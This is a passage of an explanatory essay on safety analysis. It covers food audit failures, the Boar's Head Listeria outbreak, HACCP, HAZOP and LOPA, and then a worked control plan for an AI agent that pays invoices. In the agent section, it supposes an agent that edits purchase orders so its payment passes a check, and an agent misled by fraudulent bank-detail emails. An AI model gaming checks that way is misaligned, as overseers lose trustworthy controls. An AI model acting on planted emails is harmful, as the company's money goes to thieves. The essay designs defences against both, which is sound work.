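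Powell and colleagues describe similar failures elsewhere. The same firm had rated an Iowa egg producer "superior" before a 2010 outbreak that led to about 2,000 illnesses and a recall of 500 million eggs. The plant that made the snack Veggie Booty had an "excellent" rating before a 2007 outbreak, but the audit did not cover its ingredient suppliers.

Audit scores may still be useful despite such cases. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 plants, 900 have good scores and 100 have poor ones. If 1% of the good plants and 3% of the poor ones cause an outbreak, nine of the 12 outbreaks will come from plants with good scores, even though plants with poor scores are three times as likely to cause one. Judging the scores therefore requires comparing the outbreak rates of the two groups.

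When Powell and colleagues wrote, nobody had done this for food audits. The closest evidence came from government restaurant inspections. Researchers in Tennessee examined more than 160,000 inspections over seven years and found no difference in scores between restaurants with outbreaks and those without. A ten-year study of American railways found that high audit scores were partly associated with better legal compliance but not necessarily with better safety. Neither setting is a food factory, but both results suggest that an audit can measure compliance without measuring risk.

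Powell and colleagues blame several features of the audits. An auditor sees a small fraction of the year's production and only the records the company provides. Many auditors work through long checklists, which make their work more consistent but leave less room for judgement. An auditor cannot stop production and need not tell the authorities about a serious failure. A supplier who gets a poor score may hire a different auditor next time.

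### The Boar's Head outbreak

In 2024, liverwurst from a Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, caused an outbreak of *Listeria monocytogenes*. According to FSIS's *Review of the Boar's Head Listeria monocytogenes Outbreak* (2025), 61 people in 19 states, with a median age of 78, fell ill. Sixty were hospitalized and ten died.

The plant cooked its liverwurst in tanks of hot water, then cooled and packed it. Cooking kills *Listeria*, but the bacterium lives in damp corners of factories and can reach the meat after cooking, before it is packed. It also grows at refrigerator temperatures, and people eat liverwurst without cooking it again. If the contamination came after cooking, controlling that step perfectly would not have prevented this outbreak.

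American rules give plants three ways to control *Listeria* after cooking. A plant can treat the product again to kill the bacteria and add something that slows their growth, do only one of these, or rely on sanitation alone. Boar's Head relied on sanitation alone. In HACCP's terms, it left a deadly hazard to a prerequisite programme, with no later step to catch a failure.

Inspectors knew the plant's sanitation was poor. Between January and July 2024, Virginia state inspectors working there on behalf of FSIS carried out 1,048 inspection tasks and recorded 35 violations (FSIS, 2024). They found meat residue on equipment before production started on nine separate dates, as well as black mould, flies in vats of pickling solution, and water dripping from a ceiling. Similar problems went back to at least 2019, according to *Boar's Head inspection documents show years of safety problems preceded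 outbreak* (Beach, 2026).

Each time, the plant had to clean up the particular fault. It treated its own test results in much the same way. When a surface swab suggested *Listeria*, staff cleaned the spot and retested it. A September 2022 FSIS assessment had found residue on equipment that the plant's staff had already passed as clean, along with leaks and holes in the walls. The assessment ended with the words "No follow up visit is necessary" (quoted by the food safety lawyer Bill Marler in *Has FSIS been “asleep at the switch” since 2022?*).

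FSIS had an early-warning system meant to identify plants like this one. It flagged any plant whose rate of violations related to public health passed 2.49%. From April to June 2024, the rate at Jarratt was 1.47%. Such a rate doesn't show whether a fault is repeated, and hundreds of satisfactory checks keep it low even when inspectors find the same fault nine times. In its review, FSIS concluded that the records showed a pattern of conditions that raised the risk of *Listeria*, and that inspectors should consider whether repeated violations point to a failure of the whole system.

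Product tests did not reveal the problem either. FSIS tested the plant's products monthly, the highest frequency in its routine programme. If one package in 100 had contained *Listeria*, twelve tests a year would have had only an 11% chance of finding any. In July 2024, during the outbreak, investigators took 81 samples at the plant, including 20 of finished product. The only positive came from a pallet jack, a trolley that staff used in both the raw and the ready-to-eat areas. According to *I asked USDA where the Boar's Head criminal investigation stands* (Marler, 2026), the plant had no written plan to keep employees from carrying contamination between production lines. An unopened package that Maryland health officials had collected from a shop proved that the liverwurst was contaminated.

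Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat and closed the plant in September 2024. The plant reopened in February 2026 with federal inspectors instead of state ones, a change Henderson (2025) had reported in *USDA Taking Over Boar’s Head Inspections From State Officials*.

At Senator Richard Blumenthal's request, the USDA's inspector general opened an inquiry into how the warnings were handled, according to AM 920 The Answer's *USDA launches an internal investigation into the deadly Boar's Head outbreak*. USDA OIG's *FY25 Annual Plan* (2024) then included a review of how FSIS oversees Virginia's inspection programme at selected plants.

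FSIS now has inspectors check every ready-to-eat plant weekly for warning signs such as condensation, building work and positive tests for any species of *Listeria*. *USDA to expand testing at deli counters* (Beach, 2026) reports that from January 2027 inspectors will also take four swabs from plant surfaces whenever they collect a product sample. Laboratories will test the swabs for harmless species as well as the dangerous one, because a place where one can live will also suit the other. This should give earlier warning than product tests, if someone reviews the results together.

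### Hazards that no step can remove

Sperber, the microbiologist who had worked on HACCP at Pillsbury, argued in 2005 that the method cannot work all the way from farm to table. In his view, it succeeded in food processing because processors had steps, such as cooking and pasteurisation, that reliably eliminate the hazard. Lettuce farmers and slaughterhouses that sell raw chicken have no such step. If they follow the procedure anyway, they will label some weaker measure a critical control point and may trust it too much. Sperber wanted them to rely on good prerequisite programmes instead.

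The history of chicken since 2000 fits this argument, because a plant can wash and chill a carcass but must leave the cooking to the customer. Minced beef fits it less well. It isn't cooked at the plant either, yet the share of samples with *Salmonella* fell from 7.5% to 1.1%, so a process without a definitive control can still become much safer. This may be because several partial controls can add up to a good one. Ollinger and Moore found that no single piece of equipment they tested significantly reduced *Salmonella*, but groups of technologies did in cattle and chicken plants. HACCP's decision tree gives little help in working out how many partial controls are enough.

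The tree's yes-or-no answers are a related problem, because risk varies by degrees. Cleaning the slicer that touches cooked meat and cleaning the car park can both end up under "sanitation", although a lapse at the slicer could kill someone. A step that narrowly misses being a CCP may lose its critical limit and its written response to a deviation. The international standard ISO 22000 has a middle category meant to fill this gap, the operational prerequisite programme, for important measures that are not CCPs. An advantage of categories is that a manager has to decide, and cannot hide a weak control behind a middling score.

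The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 moved the United States towards a wider set of controls. Under the FDA's rules for that law, food companies still analyse their hazards, but the preventive controls they then choose need not be at critical control points. These include sanitation, allergen separation and supplier checks, as well as process steps such as cooking. The company must monitor each control, correct failures and verify that the control works, to the extent appropriate to the control and its importance. A bakery that relies on cleaning to keep nuts out of plain biscuits must therefore manage that cleaning as a safety control, even though cleaning involves no temperature to measure.

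Meat and poultry plants remain under the USDA's HACCP rules, so the law did not apply to the liverwurst. It may not have helped even if it had applied. Inspectors at Jarratt were already checking sanitation and recording what they found, and renaming the cleaning programme would not have made anyone add up the violations.

### Six ways to fail

The food industry's record suggests six failures to look for in any plan of this kind, including one for the agent that pays invoices.

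- **Missed hazard.** Before a deadly outbreak from cantaloupes in 2011, research on the fruit had focused on *Salmonella*, but the melons carried *Listeria*. A team might likewise plan for wrong amounts on invoices and never think of a changed bank account.
- **Control left to a weak prerequisite.** Boar's Head relied on cleaning with nothing behind it. An equivalent for the agent would be a general instruction to be careful with bank details.
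- **Stale plan.** Boar's Head rebuilt smokehouses in May 2024, and building work is now one of the warning signs that inspectors look for. For an agent, the change might be a new model or an extra tool.
- **Paper compliance.** Staff can complete every record and close every violation while the hazard remains. An approver who clicks "yes" on every payment also produces perfect records.
- **Audit as snapshot.** The Peanut Corporation knew when its auditor was coming. A review of one week's invoices, announced in advance, would have the same weakness.
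- **No definitive control.** A slaughterhouse cannot make raw chicken sterile. Some invoices are for work, such as advice given over the telephone, that no document can prove anyone did.

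## How process hazard analysis finds deviations and counts safeguards

A HACCP team finds hazards mainly by brainstorming, so it can miss one that nobody thinks of. The HACCP decision tree also gives little help when several partial controls have to work together. The chemical industry has a process hazard analysis (PHA) method for each problem. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team uses a fixed set of prompts to work out what could go wrong in each part of a plant. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst estimates how often an accident would still happen with the safeguards in place.

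HAZOP came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a large British chemical company. In the early 1960s, ICI was building bigger plants and having trouble getting them to run properly. Three people met three days a week for four months to study the design of a new plant for phenol, a raw material for plastics. They first looked for alternatives to each part of the design. Later they asked how each part might depart from what the designers intended, and this question became the core of the method. Interest outside ICI grew after an explosion at Flixborough, England, killed 28 people in 1974.

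### Nodes, guide words and deviations

A HAZOP team works from detailed drawings that show every pipe, valve and instrument. It usually includes a designer, someone who operates the plant, a leader from outside the design team and a person to take notes. They proceed as follows:

1. Divide the process into nodes, which are sections small enough to discuss in one go.
2. State the design intent of the node, meaning what it is supposed to do, with numbers where possible.
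3. Combine a guide word, such as "no" or "more", with a feature of the node, such as flow or pressure. The result is a deviation, for example "no flow".
4. List what could cause the deviation and what would follow if nothing stopped it.
5. List the existing safeguards and judge whether they are enough.
6. If they are not, record an action and who will carry it out. Then take the next guide word and, eventually, the next node.

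"Deviation" is a broader term in HAZOP than in HACCP, where it means a failure to meet a critical limit. In HAZOP, it covers any departure from the design intent, even if nobody has set a limit for it.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a useful example, an ammonia store that supplies a fertiliser factory. The store has ten pressurised tanks, and each may hold up to 100 tonnes of liquid ammonia at up to 17 bar. Trucks bring 24 tonnes at a time to a station 200 metres away. The ammonia flows into a tank because the pressure in the truck is higher. If ammonia escapes, it forms a toxic cloud.

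Suppose the node is the transfer from truck to tank. The design intent is to move 24 tonnes of ammonia into a tank that has room for it, without exceeding 100 tonnes or 17 bar. The entries below are invented for illustration.

| Guide word | Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | Someone left a valve closed | Late delivery | Operator sees that the level is not rising | None |
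| More | Too much ammonia in the tank | Operator connects the truck to a full tank | Tank may burst | Level alarm, automatic shut-off valve, relief valve | Check that the three are independent |
| Less | Slow flow | Partly blocked filter | Late delivery | Routine cleaning | None |
| Reverse | Ammonia flows back into the truck | Pressure is higher in the tank | Truck overfills | One-way valve | Test the valve yearly |
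| As well as | Water enters with the ammonia | Someone washed the unloading arm and did not drain it | Contaminated product | Written procedure | Add a drain check |
| Part of | Driver closes only one of two valves | Hurry at the end of a shift | Small leak on disconnection | Gas detector | Add a second signature |
| Other than | Truck drives off while connected | Driver thinks unloading has finished | Arm tears off and ammonia escapes | Wheel chocks | Fit a barrier that stays down until the arm is free |

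For the "more" row, a 200-cubic-metre tank would hold about 122 tonnes at 20°C if completely full of liquid. The 100-tonne limit leaves room for the liquid to expand, but adding a full truckload to 100 tonnes would bring the total to 124. Once a tank has no gas space left, even slight warming raises the pressure steeply.

Two of the seven rows lead only to a late delivery, the kind of problem that "operability" in the name covers. The most alarming row, in which the truck drives off, doesn't involve flow, pressure or temperature, so a team that looked only at the instruments on its drawings could easily miss it.

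Analysts can also apply guide words to procedures. For the instruction "close the valve, then disconnect", they can identify deviations such as skipping a step, closing the wrong valve or doing the steps in the wrong order. Start-up, shutdown and maintenance depend on such instructions, as do agents that follow a written procedure.

The guide words make it hard to skip a deviation, but Rushton, Gowers and colleagues point out in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that a team can consider every deviation and still fail to recognise a cause or a consequence. The same fault often comes up under several guide words, which gives the team a second chance to notice it but also makes the meetings tedious. A medium-sized plant needs about 40 meetings. In *HAZOP*, Pasman and Rogers recommend limiting each one to half a day, because people are much less productive after a morning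 of brainstorming.

### Multiplying the layers

A HAZOP record may list three safeguards against an overfilled tank without any indication of how much each is worth. In LOPA, an analyst takes one cause and one consequence from the record and makes a rough estimate:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

The initiating event is the failure that starts the sequence. PFD, the probability of failure on demand, is the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. The company compares the resulting frequency with the frequency it has decided to tolerate for harm of that severity. If the result is too high, the company adds a safeguard, improves an existing one or changes the process.

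Suppose ten trucks a year deliver to the ammonia store and an operator picks a full tank once in 100 deliveries. The initiating event then happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Because a burst tank could kill people, the company tolerates one burst in 100,000 years. The PFDs below are round figures of the kind analysts commonly use.

| Layer | PFD | Frequency if this layer also fails |
|---|---|---|
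| None | – | Once in 10 years |
| Level alarm and operator's response | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| Automatic shut-off valve | 0.01 | Once in 10,000 years |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

The estimate is ten times better than the target. But the multiplication is valid only for safeguards that pass three tests:

- **Effective.** The layer must be able to prevent this particular accident, in time and without help from the others. A relief valve sized for gas may be too small for liquid.
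- **Independent.** The layer must work regardless of what started the problem and whether the other layers have failed.
- **Auditable.** Someone must be able to inspect and test the layer and show from records that it deserves its PFD.

Independence is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the operator picked the full tank because its level gauge had stuck at a low reading. If the alarm and the shut-off valve take their signal from the same gauge, neither will respond. Only the relief valve is left, and the estimate becomes

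0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

or once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times more often than the company tolerates. The HAZOP record would look the same in both cases, with three safeguards in the column.

A layer that is effective against one harm can also be useless against another. A relief valve may save the tank by releasing ammonia, but the ammonia can still cause harm, depending on where it goes. A list of ten common PHA mistakes from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) begins with stopping the analysis at overpressure and overlooking where a relief valve discharges.

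The audit test matters because an emergency device can sit broken for months before anyone needs it. If the shut-off valve fails at an average rate of λ times a year and staff test it every T years, a fault will on average have been present for half the interval when they find it. This gives

PFD ≈ λT / 2

A valve that fails once in 50 years and is tested every year has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01. If it is tested only once in five years, the PFD rises to about 0.05, although the valve itself is no worse. *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents* (Wang, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) catalogued the contributing factors in 79 serious incidents from 2010 to 2019. The three most common were design, preventive maintenance, and a broad category of safeguards, controls and layers of protection.

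Analysts usually assign a PFD of 0.1, or one failure in ten, to an operator who responds to an alarm. They give no credit unless the alarm is clear, the response is known and the operator has enough time to carry it out, often at least ten minutes. The alarm, the operator and the valve that the operator closes count as one layer because the response needs all three. A second operator who watches the same screen usually adds no credit. By the same convention, a person who approves an agent's payments would get credit for stopping at most nine in ten bad payments, and only with the time and information to judge them.

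### What American law requires

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a PHA wherever a process involves more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The August 2026 text of the rule, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, lets employers choose from six named methods, including HAZOP, or use an equivalent. Employers must first compile written information on the chemicals, the equipment, and the safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure.

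The team must have expertise in engineering and in operating the process. At least one member has to be an employee with experience of that particular process, and one has to know the chosen method. Their analysis must cover:

- the hazards of the process;
- earlier incidents that could have led to a catastrophe;
- the controls, how they relate to one another, and what happens if they fail;
- the location of the facilities;
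- human factors;
- the possible effects on employees if controls fail, in qualitative terms.

The rule therefore does not require LOPA or any other calculation, and it sets no tolerable frequency. A company can comply by listing its safeguards and judging them adequate.

Employers also have to resolve the team's recommendations, document what they did, and keep the analysis for the life of the process. A qualified team must update and revalidate it at least every five years. Between these reviews, employers must follow a separate procedure for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, except for like-for-like replacements, and consider each change's effect on safety before making it. If a supplier replaces the model behind an agent every few months, checking each change would be much more useful than the five-year review.

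Employees have a right to see the analysis, but according to Pasman and Rogers, operators usually know little about their own plant's HAZOP results and sometimes cannot get them.

### The Chevron refinery fire

On 6 August 2012 a pipe in a crude oil unit failed at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Hot oil leaked out, formed a vapour cloud and caught fire. Nineteen workers caught in the cloud escaped, and about 15,000 people nearby sought medical treatment. The US Chemical Safety Board lists the accident in *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*.

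Sulphur compounds in the oil had gradually thinned the pipe's steel wall. Refinery engineers had known about this type of corrosion for decades, and Chevron had done a PHA of the unit. The board's investigators found that the PHA dealt with corrosion only in general terms. It listed suitable metal, inspection and maintenance, and extra wall thickness as safeguards, but the team had not checked whether these were effective for those pipes.

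On paper, the pipe had several safeguards. LOPA's tests would have required someone to show that each could prevent this kind of failure and to produce the inspection records. An AI agent plan could easily have the same weakness if it lists "staff training" and "careful prompting" as safeguards against a fraudulent invoice.

### How much teams miss

Chevron's PHA was not unusual. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009) had already used the board's investigations to show how PHAs miss or underestimate hazards. MacGregor's *Results Matter* summarises the cases, which were 21 major incidents from 1998 to 2008 that killed 39 people and injured 282. The most common fault in the PHAs was failing to identify credible causes.

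The board investigates accidents, so its cases don't show how often a PHA found a danger and someone fixed it. Many accidents happen where the law does not require a PHA. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, describes an analysis of 68 board investigations in which only about 40% of the accidents occurred in processes covered by the OSHA rule. Non-routine work and safeguards were among the leading problems in that analysis.

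A better test would be to take known incidents and count how many of their causes a hazard study would have found. Suokas and Pyy (1988) did this in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods*, using 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors four methods, including HAZOP, would have identified in a study of the whole plant.

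| Where the contributing factor lay | Share the methods would have identified |
|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 66% |
| Human actions | 49% |
| Management and information | 33% |
| All factors | 55% |

These figures are for the four methods together and are based on the researchers' judgement about hypothetical studies. A real team might do worse, since it would not know which incidents would occur. The order of the results is plausible, because a drawing shows pipes and valves but not a tired technician or a missing instruction. Maintenance errors, design errors and misdiagnosis of the state of the process were the hardest to identify. Misdiagnosis is a particular concern for agents, which often act on mistaken beliefs about what has already happened.

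MacGregor compared three real HAZOPs at oil and gas facilities with a rival method, in which the analyst follows the flow through the drawings and asks what would happen if each component failed. The HAZOPs listed 822 causes and the rival method 1,682. At the largest facility, a unit that turns heavy oil into lighter products, 95 causes appeared only in the HAZOP and 1,024 only in the rival review.

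MacGregor promotes the rival method, which is a reason for caution. For the two smaller facilities, the comparison used lists prepared from drawings, without a second team meeting. A longer list is also not always better, because many of the causes may be trivial. Even so, the 95 causes show that the method that found twice as many still missed some, including things that only operators or maintenance staff would know.

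The reasons for the gaps are more useful than the totals. Two of the three HAZOP teams never considered a fire. Teams also assumed they had covered a power failure because they had looked at each pump and valve separately, but a power failure can stop many of them at once. Primatech recommends global nodes, which represent the whole process, to catch such causes. Some teams assumed that valves were in the positions shown on the drawings. HACCP teams guard against a similar mistake by comparing the flow diagram with the factory floor.

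Fatigue may have contributed. For the first node, the first HAZOP produced 96% as many causes as the rival method, followed by 115%, 39% and 20% for the next three. MacGregor suggests that the team grew tired or ran out of time, but the second HAZOP showed no such decline.

*Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) compared the safeguards listed in 16 HAZOPs of similar Indonesian oil and gas facilities with those on the plant drawings. The share of safeguards that the teams had recorded varied significantly with the leader's experience and the consistency of the method. Later revalidations tended to be more complete.

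Companies also mean different things by HAZOP. Rushton and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators in the 1990s and found that a large majority had modified the standard industry guide. Some recorded only the problems that led to an action, while others made an entry for every guide word. They differed in how far they examined start-up, shutdown and maintenance separately. Tew and Bridges estimate in *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017) that most PHAs address less than 10% of the hazards in those phases, and that fewer than about 30% of PHAs address damage such as corrosion.

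The Process Improvement Institute, the consultancy where Tew and Bridges work, nevertheless defends HAZOP. It argues that a study finds nearly all major accident scenarios if it covers start-up and shutdown, has a competent leader and expert members, and uses up-to-date drawings and procedures. The two positions are compatible, since a good method can be badly applied. But the defence is hard to test, because when a HAZOP misses an accident, at least one of these conditions will nearly always have failed somewhere. The record of ordinary studies is a better guide for a company that wants to know what its own study is likely to miss.

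A company also cannot rely on its own accident-free record. Rushton and colleagues note that 15 years of satisfactory operation would not show that a plant's emergency devices are adequate. If an accident happens on average once in 1,000 years, the chance of avoiding it for 15 years is 0.999^15, or about 98.5%.

Software has not solved the problem so far. Pasman and Rogers review attempts since the late 1980s to automate HAZOP with rules and models of the plant. Only about 10–30% of the scenarios from one system were correct and useful, although other developers report much better results. Nobody had compared the systems on the same plants. Current language models, which came later, may do better, but a model that reads only the drawings would still lack the operators' knowledge.

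### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

The ammonia store in the HAZOP example comes from a European project called ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from research institutes, a consultancy, a university and a regulator analysed the risks of the same plant. They had the same documents, visited the site once and agreed on some assumptions. The coordinators, Lauridsen and colleagues, then compared the results.

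All seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, though their detailed scenarios differed substantially. Lauridsen and colleagues say this finding applies only to the scenarios that mattered for calculating the overall risk. They warn that extending it to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they reveal hazards and the measures to prevent them.

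The teams' frequency estimates varied widely. For a break in the connection between a truck and the unloading arm, they ranged from once in about 270 years to once in about 6.7 million years, a ratio of roughly 25,000. The number of deliveries explains little of this difference, since every team assumed either 10 or 20 a year. Teams used different failure data and considered different causes. In the highest estimate, most of the frequency came from a category that includes excessive movement of the arm, so one extra line in a HAZOP table can change the result by orders of magnitude.

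The teams' estimates of how often a pressurised tank would rupture ranged from once in 77,000 years to once in two million years. A company with a target of once in 100,000 years would need another safeguard under the first estimate but have a twentyfold margin under the second. The disagreement also affected the maps that planners use. The zone in which a resident's annual risk of death exceeded one in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 metres in one analysis and 1,310 metres in another.

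The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed much more closely on the order of the scenarios. All six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank last, and four ranked a break in the ship's unloading connection first. LOPA is therefore more reliable for comparing two arrangements of safeguards with the same data than for predicting how often an accident will happen.

The seventh team ranked accidents by counting barriers, its term for the independent failures that would have to coincide, instead of calculating frequencies. By this count, the ship connection was among the least likely accidents because it had four barriers, and the truck's tank was among the most likely because it had only one or two. This nearly reversed the other teams' ranking. Lauridsen and colleagues say this happened because the team did not consider how strong each barrier was. Four checks that each miss half the problems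 let through one in 16, while a single check with a PFD of 0.001 lets through one in 1,000. A company that counts the approval steps around its agent could make the same mistake.

### What PHA adds to HACCP, and what it lacks

A HACCP team could borrow the guide words for its hazard analysis. A team planning the beef patties would think of undercooking without them. Applying "as well as" to the conveyor after the oven could lead the team to ask what else might reach the cooked meat, such as *Listeria* from a dirty belt. For the agent that pays invoices, a team could apply "other than" to the bank details and consider an account that belongs to somebody else.

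LOPA gives a rough estimate of how many partial controls are enough. Two independent checks that each miss one error in ten together let through one in 100, and the company can compare this with what it is willing to lose. LOPA also requires the company to consider whether the checks are independent, since two reviewers who rely on the same faulty data may well make the same mistake.

Neither HAZOP nor LOPA has a rule for choosing the one step where control is essential. A HAZOP team can list safeguards at every node without identifying which of them is essential. LOPA multiplies its factors in any order, so a check with a PFD of 0.1 counts the same at the first step as at the last if it passes the three tests. HACCP's decision tree does provide a rule for choosing a step, based on whether a later one will control the hazard. A team can therefore use guide words to list the deviations, the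 decision tree to choose the checkpoint, and LOPA to test whether that checkpoint and the checks around it are strong enough.

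## A worked control plan for an invoice-paying agent

The plan below combines guide words, the decision tree and LOPA for the invoice-paying agent. The company is imaginary, its figures are assumptions, and nobody has tried the plan on a real agent.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published trial of HACCP on any agent workflow. The essay *Cybersecurity Is Like Food Safety* recommends HACCP as a model for computer security but reports no trial. *A Review of Machine Learning and AI Applications in Enhancing HACCP Systems* instead applies AI to HACCP and designs a system, which nobody has built, for an ice cream factory.

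*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest published work, but it uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) rather than critical control points. STPA looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback between controllers and what they control. The paper's example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, and the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues.

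Doshi and colleagues worked backwards from what people could lose, such as privacy, to rules about tool calls. One rule keeps private details out of emails unless the user agrees, and another makes the agent notify every attendee after a change. They then modelled the agent in Alloy, software that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for a violation. Alloy quickly found a leak without the rules and found none with them. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient for the modelled tools, but it comes from a formal model, not from an agent working in an office.

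### Drawing the workflow from its logs

A HACCP team checks its flow diagram against what people do on the factory floor. For an agent, the team would check the diagram against the log of the agent's tool calls. *Re-Thinking Process Mining in the AI-Based Agents Era* (2024), a paper from a field where analysts reconstruct processes from software records, defines an agent workflow as one where both the result of a task and the choice of tool can vary for the same input. A diagram of the written procedure would miss some of that variation.

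The company receives 12,000 invoices a year. The team exports three months of logs, or 3,000 runs, and counts how often each kind of call follows each other kind. Suppose it finds four habits that are not in the procedure:

- Some emails announce new bank details without an invoice. The agent updates the supplier record and the run ends. The next payment to that supplier happens weeks later, in another run.
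- When the payment system responds slowly, the agent sometimes sends the same instruction again.
- When an order number is missing, the agent writes to the supplier and pastes in parts of earlier emails.
- To correct a ledger entry, the agent sometimes deletes it and writes a new one.

The most important finding is the unprompted change of bank details. A reviewer who checks only the payment run will never see the email that led to the change.

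Logs can miss a rare route. If the agent takes a route in one run in 1,000, the chance that the route is absent from 3,000 logged runs is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The team should include logs from busy and unusual periods, such as the end of the financial year. It can also examine the software for routes the agent could take but has not yet taken. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents a tool for this, APSIS, which analyses the graph of a workflow before deployment. The paper's review of earlier failure studies traces the critical failures to the way workflow steps are connected, which is a good reason to draw the connections in the workflow diagram as carefully as the steps.

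### Guide words for tool calls

The original HAZOP guide words suit flows and pressures better than commands. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) uses an STPA checklist for software that contains AI models. The checklist covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, too long or stopped early. Most of an agent's tool calls take effect at once, so "too long" rarely applies, but an agent can easily repeat a call or address it to the wrong party.

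The team in this example uses six guide words: not done, done twice, wrong recipient, too much, too early, and other than asked. Applying each one to seven steps gives 42 combinations. Many don't identify a meaningful problem, but these seven are worth discussing.

| Guide word | Tool call | What could happen | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | Update the supplier record | The agent ignores a genuine change of bank | The payment bounces and arrives late |
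| Done twice | Release the payment | The agent repeats an instruction after a slow response | The company pays twice |
| Wrong recipient | Update the supplier record | The agent enters an account number from a false email | A thief receives the supplier's money |
| Wrong recipient | Email a supplier about an order | The agent pastes in another supplier's prices | Confidential data leaks |
| Too much | Prepare the payment | The agent reads $1,250.00 as $125,000 | The company overpays |
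| Too early | Release the payment | The agent pays before the goods arrive | The goods may never come |
| Other than asked | Write the ledger entry | The agent deletes old entries while correcting one | The company loses records |

The team drops late payment from its list of hazards because the supplier will complain and the company can then pay. It treats double payments, early payments and misread figures as one hazard, paying an amount other than what the company owes that day. Four significant hazards remain: payment to a fraudulent account, payment of a wrong amount, leaked data and destroyed records.

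Payment to a fraudulent account is a familiar hazard. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a business contact, or takes over the contact's mailbox, and redirects a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $3 billion in reported losses from this fraud in 2025, more than from any other type of crime except investment fraud. Wire transfers made up most of the losses, according to the security news site CyberScoop. These totals show that the fraud is common, but not how many attempts one company should expect or whether an agent is easier to fool than a clerk.

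### The four questions for each hazard

The team now applies the Codex decision tree to each hazard at every step where the hazard could arise or be controlled. The rows below determine the result.

| Hazard and step | 1. Do prerequisites control it? | 2. Is there a specific measure here? | 3. Will a later step control it? | 4. Can this step control it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent account, step 1 (read the email) | No | Yes, a mail filter | Yes, step 4 | – | Not a CCP |
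| Fraudulent account, step 4 (update the record) | No | Yes, a call to the supplier | No | Yes | **CCP 1** |
| Wrong amount, step 2 (extract the details) | No | Yes, a second reading | Yes, step 6 | – | Not a CCP |
| Wrong amount, step 6 (release the payment) | No | Yes, a rule | No | Yes | **CCP 2** |
| Leaked data, any step that sends text out | Yes, restricted permissions | – | – | – | Prerequisite |
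| Destroyed records, steps 4 and 7 | Yes, versioned backups | – | – | – | Prerequisite |

**Fraudulent account.** A mail filter at step 1 stops some false requests, but it may well pass one sent from the supplier's own hacked mailbox. At step 4, permissions cannot remove the hazard, since suppliers do change banks and somebody has to enter the new details. As a specific measure, an employee can call the supplier before the change takes effect, using a number already on file. A number taken from the email is useless, because a thief who wrote the email will also answer the phone.

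Question 3 is easy to answer wrongly, because the company planned to have a person approve each payment at step 6, and that later step appears to control the hazard. Suppose that on Monday a false email says a timber supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent updates the record. On Friday a genuine invoice arrives for a genuine delivery. The agent finds the order, takes the account number from the record and prepares a payment of $18,400. The approver sees a familiar supplier, the right amount, a real order and an account number that matches the record, so they approve the payment and the money goes to the thief.

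The approver misses the fraud because they compare the payment with a supplier record that the false email has already corrupted. More time or training would not help much, since the payment screen shows no sign of the fraud. The best time to catch it is when the supplier record is being changed, because the old and new details are both visible and no payment depends on them yet. The answer to question 3 is therefore no and the answer to question 4 is yes, so the change to the supplier record becomes a CCP.

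The control has to cover every way of changing those details, including any general database tool the agent can use. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), which examined the software of AI agent projects, treats a problem as undercovered when a project controls only one route to it. The simplest solution here is for the record system to refuse any new account number, whoever submits it, until an employee has logged the call.

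The check for a **wrong amount** belongs at the payment's release, where software can compare the payment with the purchase order by simple arithmetic. The order is a good reference because purchasing staff created it before the invoice arrived, and the agent can read it but not change it. The check therefore works even if the agent misread something earlier. It also catches errors that enter after extraction, such as a repeated payment instruction, which a check at step 2 would miss. The only later step is the ledger entry, which happens after the money has been sent.

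The rule works only if the agent cannot edit purchase orders. Otherwise, an agent trying to complete its task might "correct" an order to match the invoice, and the rule would then miss both hazards. Some invoices, such as a bill for telephone advice, have no purchase order. The rule blocks these, and the manager whose budget covers the work has to decide whether to pay.

**Leaked data.** Permission limits suit this problem better than a single checkpoint, because the agent can leak information at any step where it sends text outside the company. While the agent handles an invoice, its login opens only that supplier's files. It can email only addresses already on the supplier's record, using a template with blanks for the invoice number and order number. These limits reduce both the information the agent can leak and the number of people who could receive it.

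For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues similarly suggest blocking emails after the agent has read the event list, hiding unrelated events from it, or allowing only approved templates. In each case they want software outside the agent to enforce the rule. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agent products, nine of the 35 participants controlled which data their agents could read and which tools they could use.

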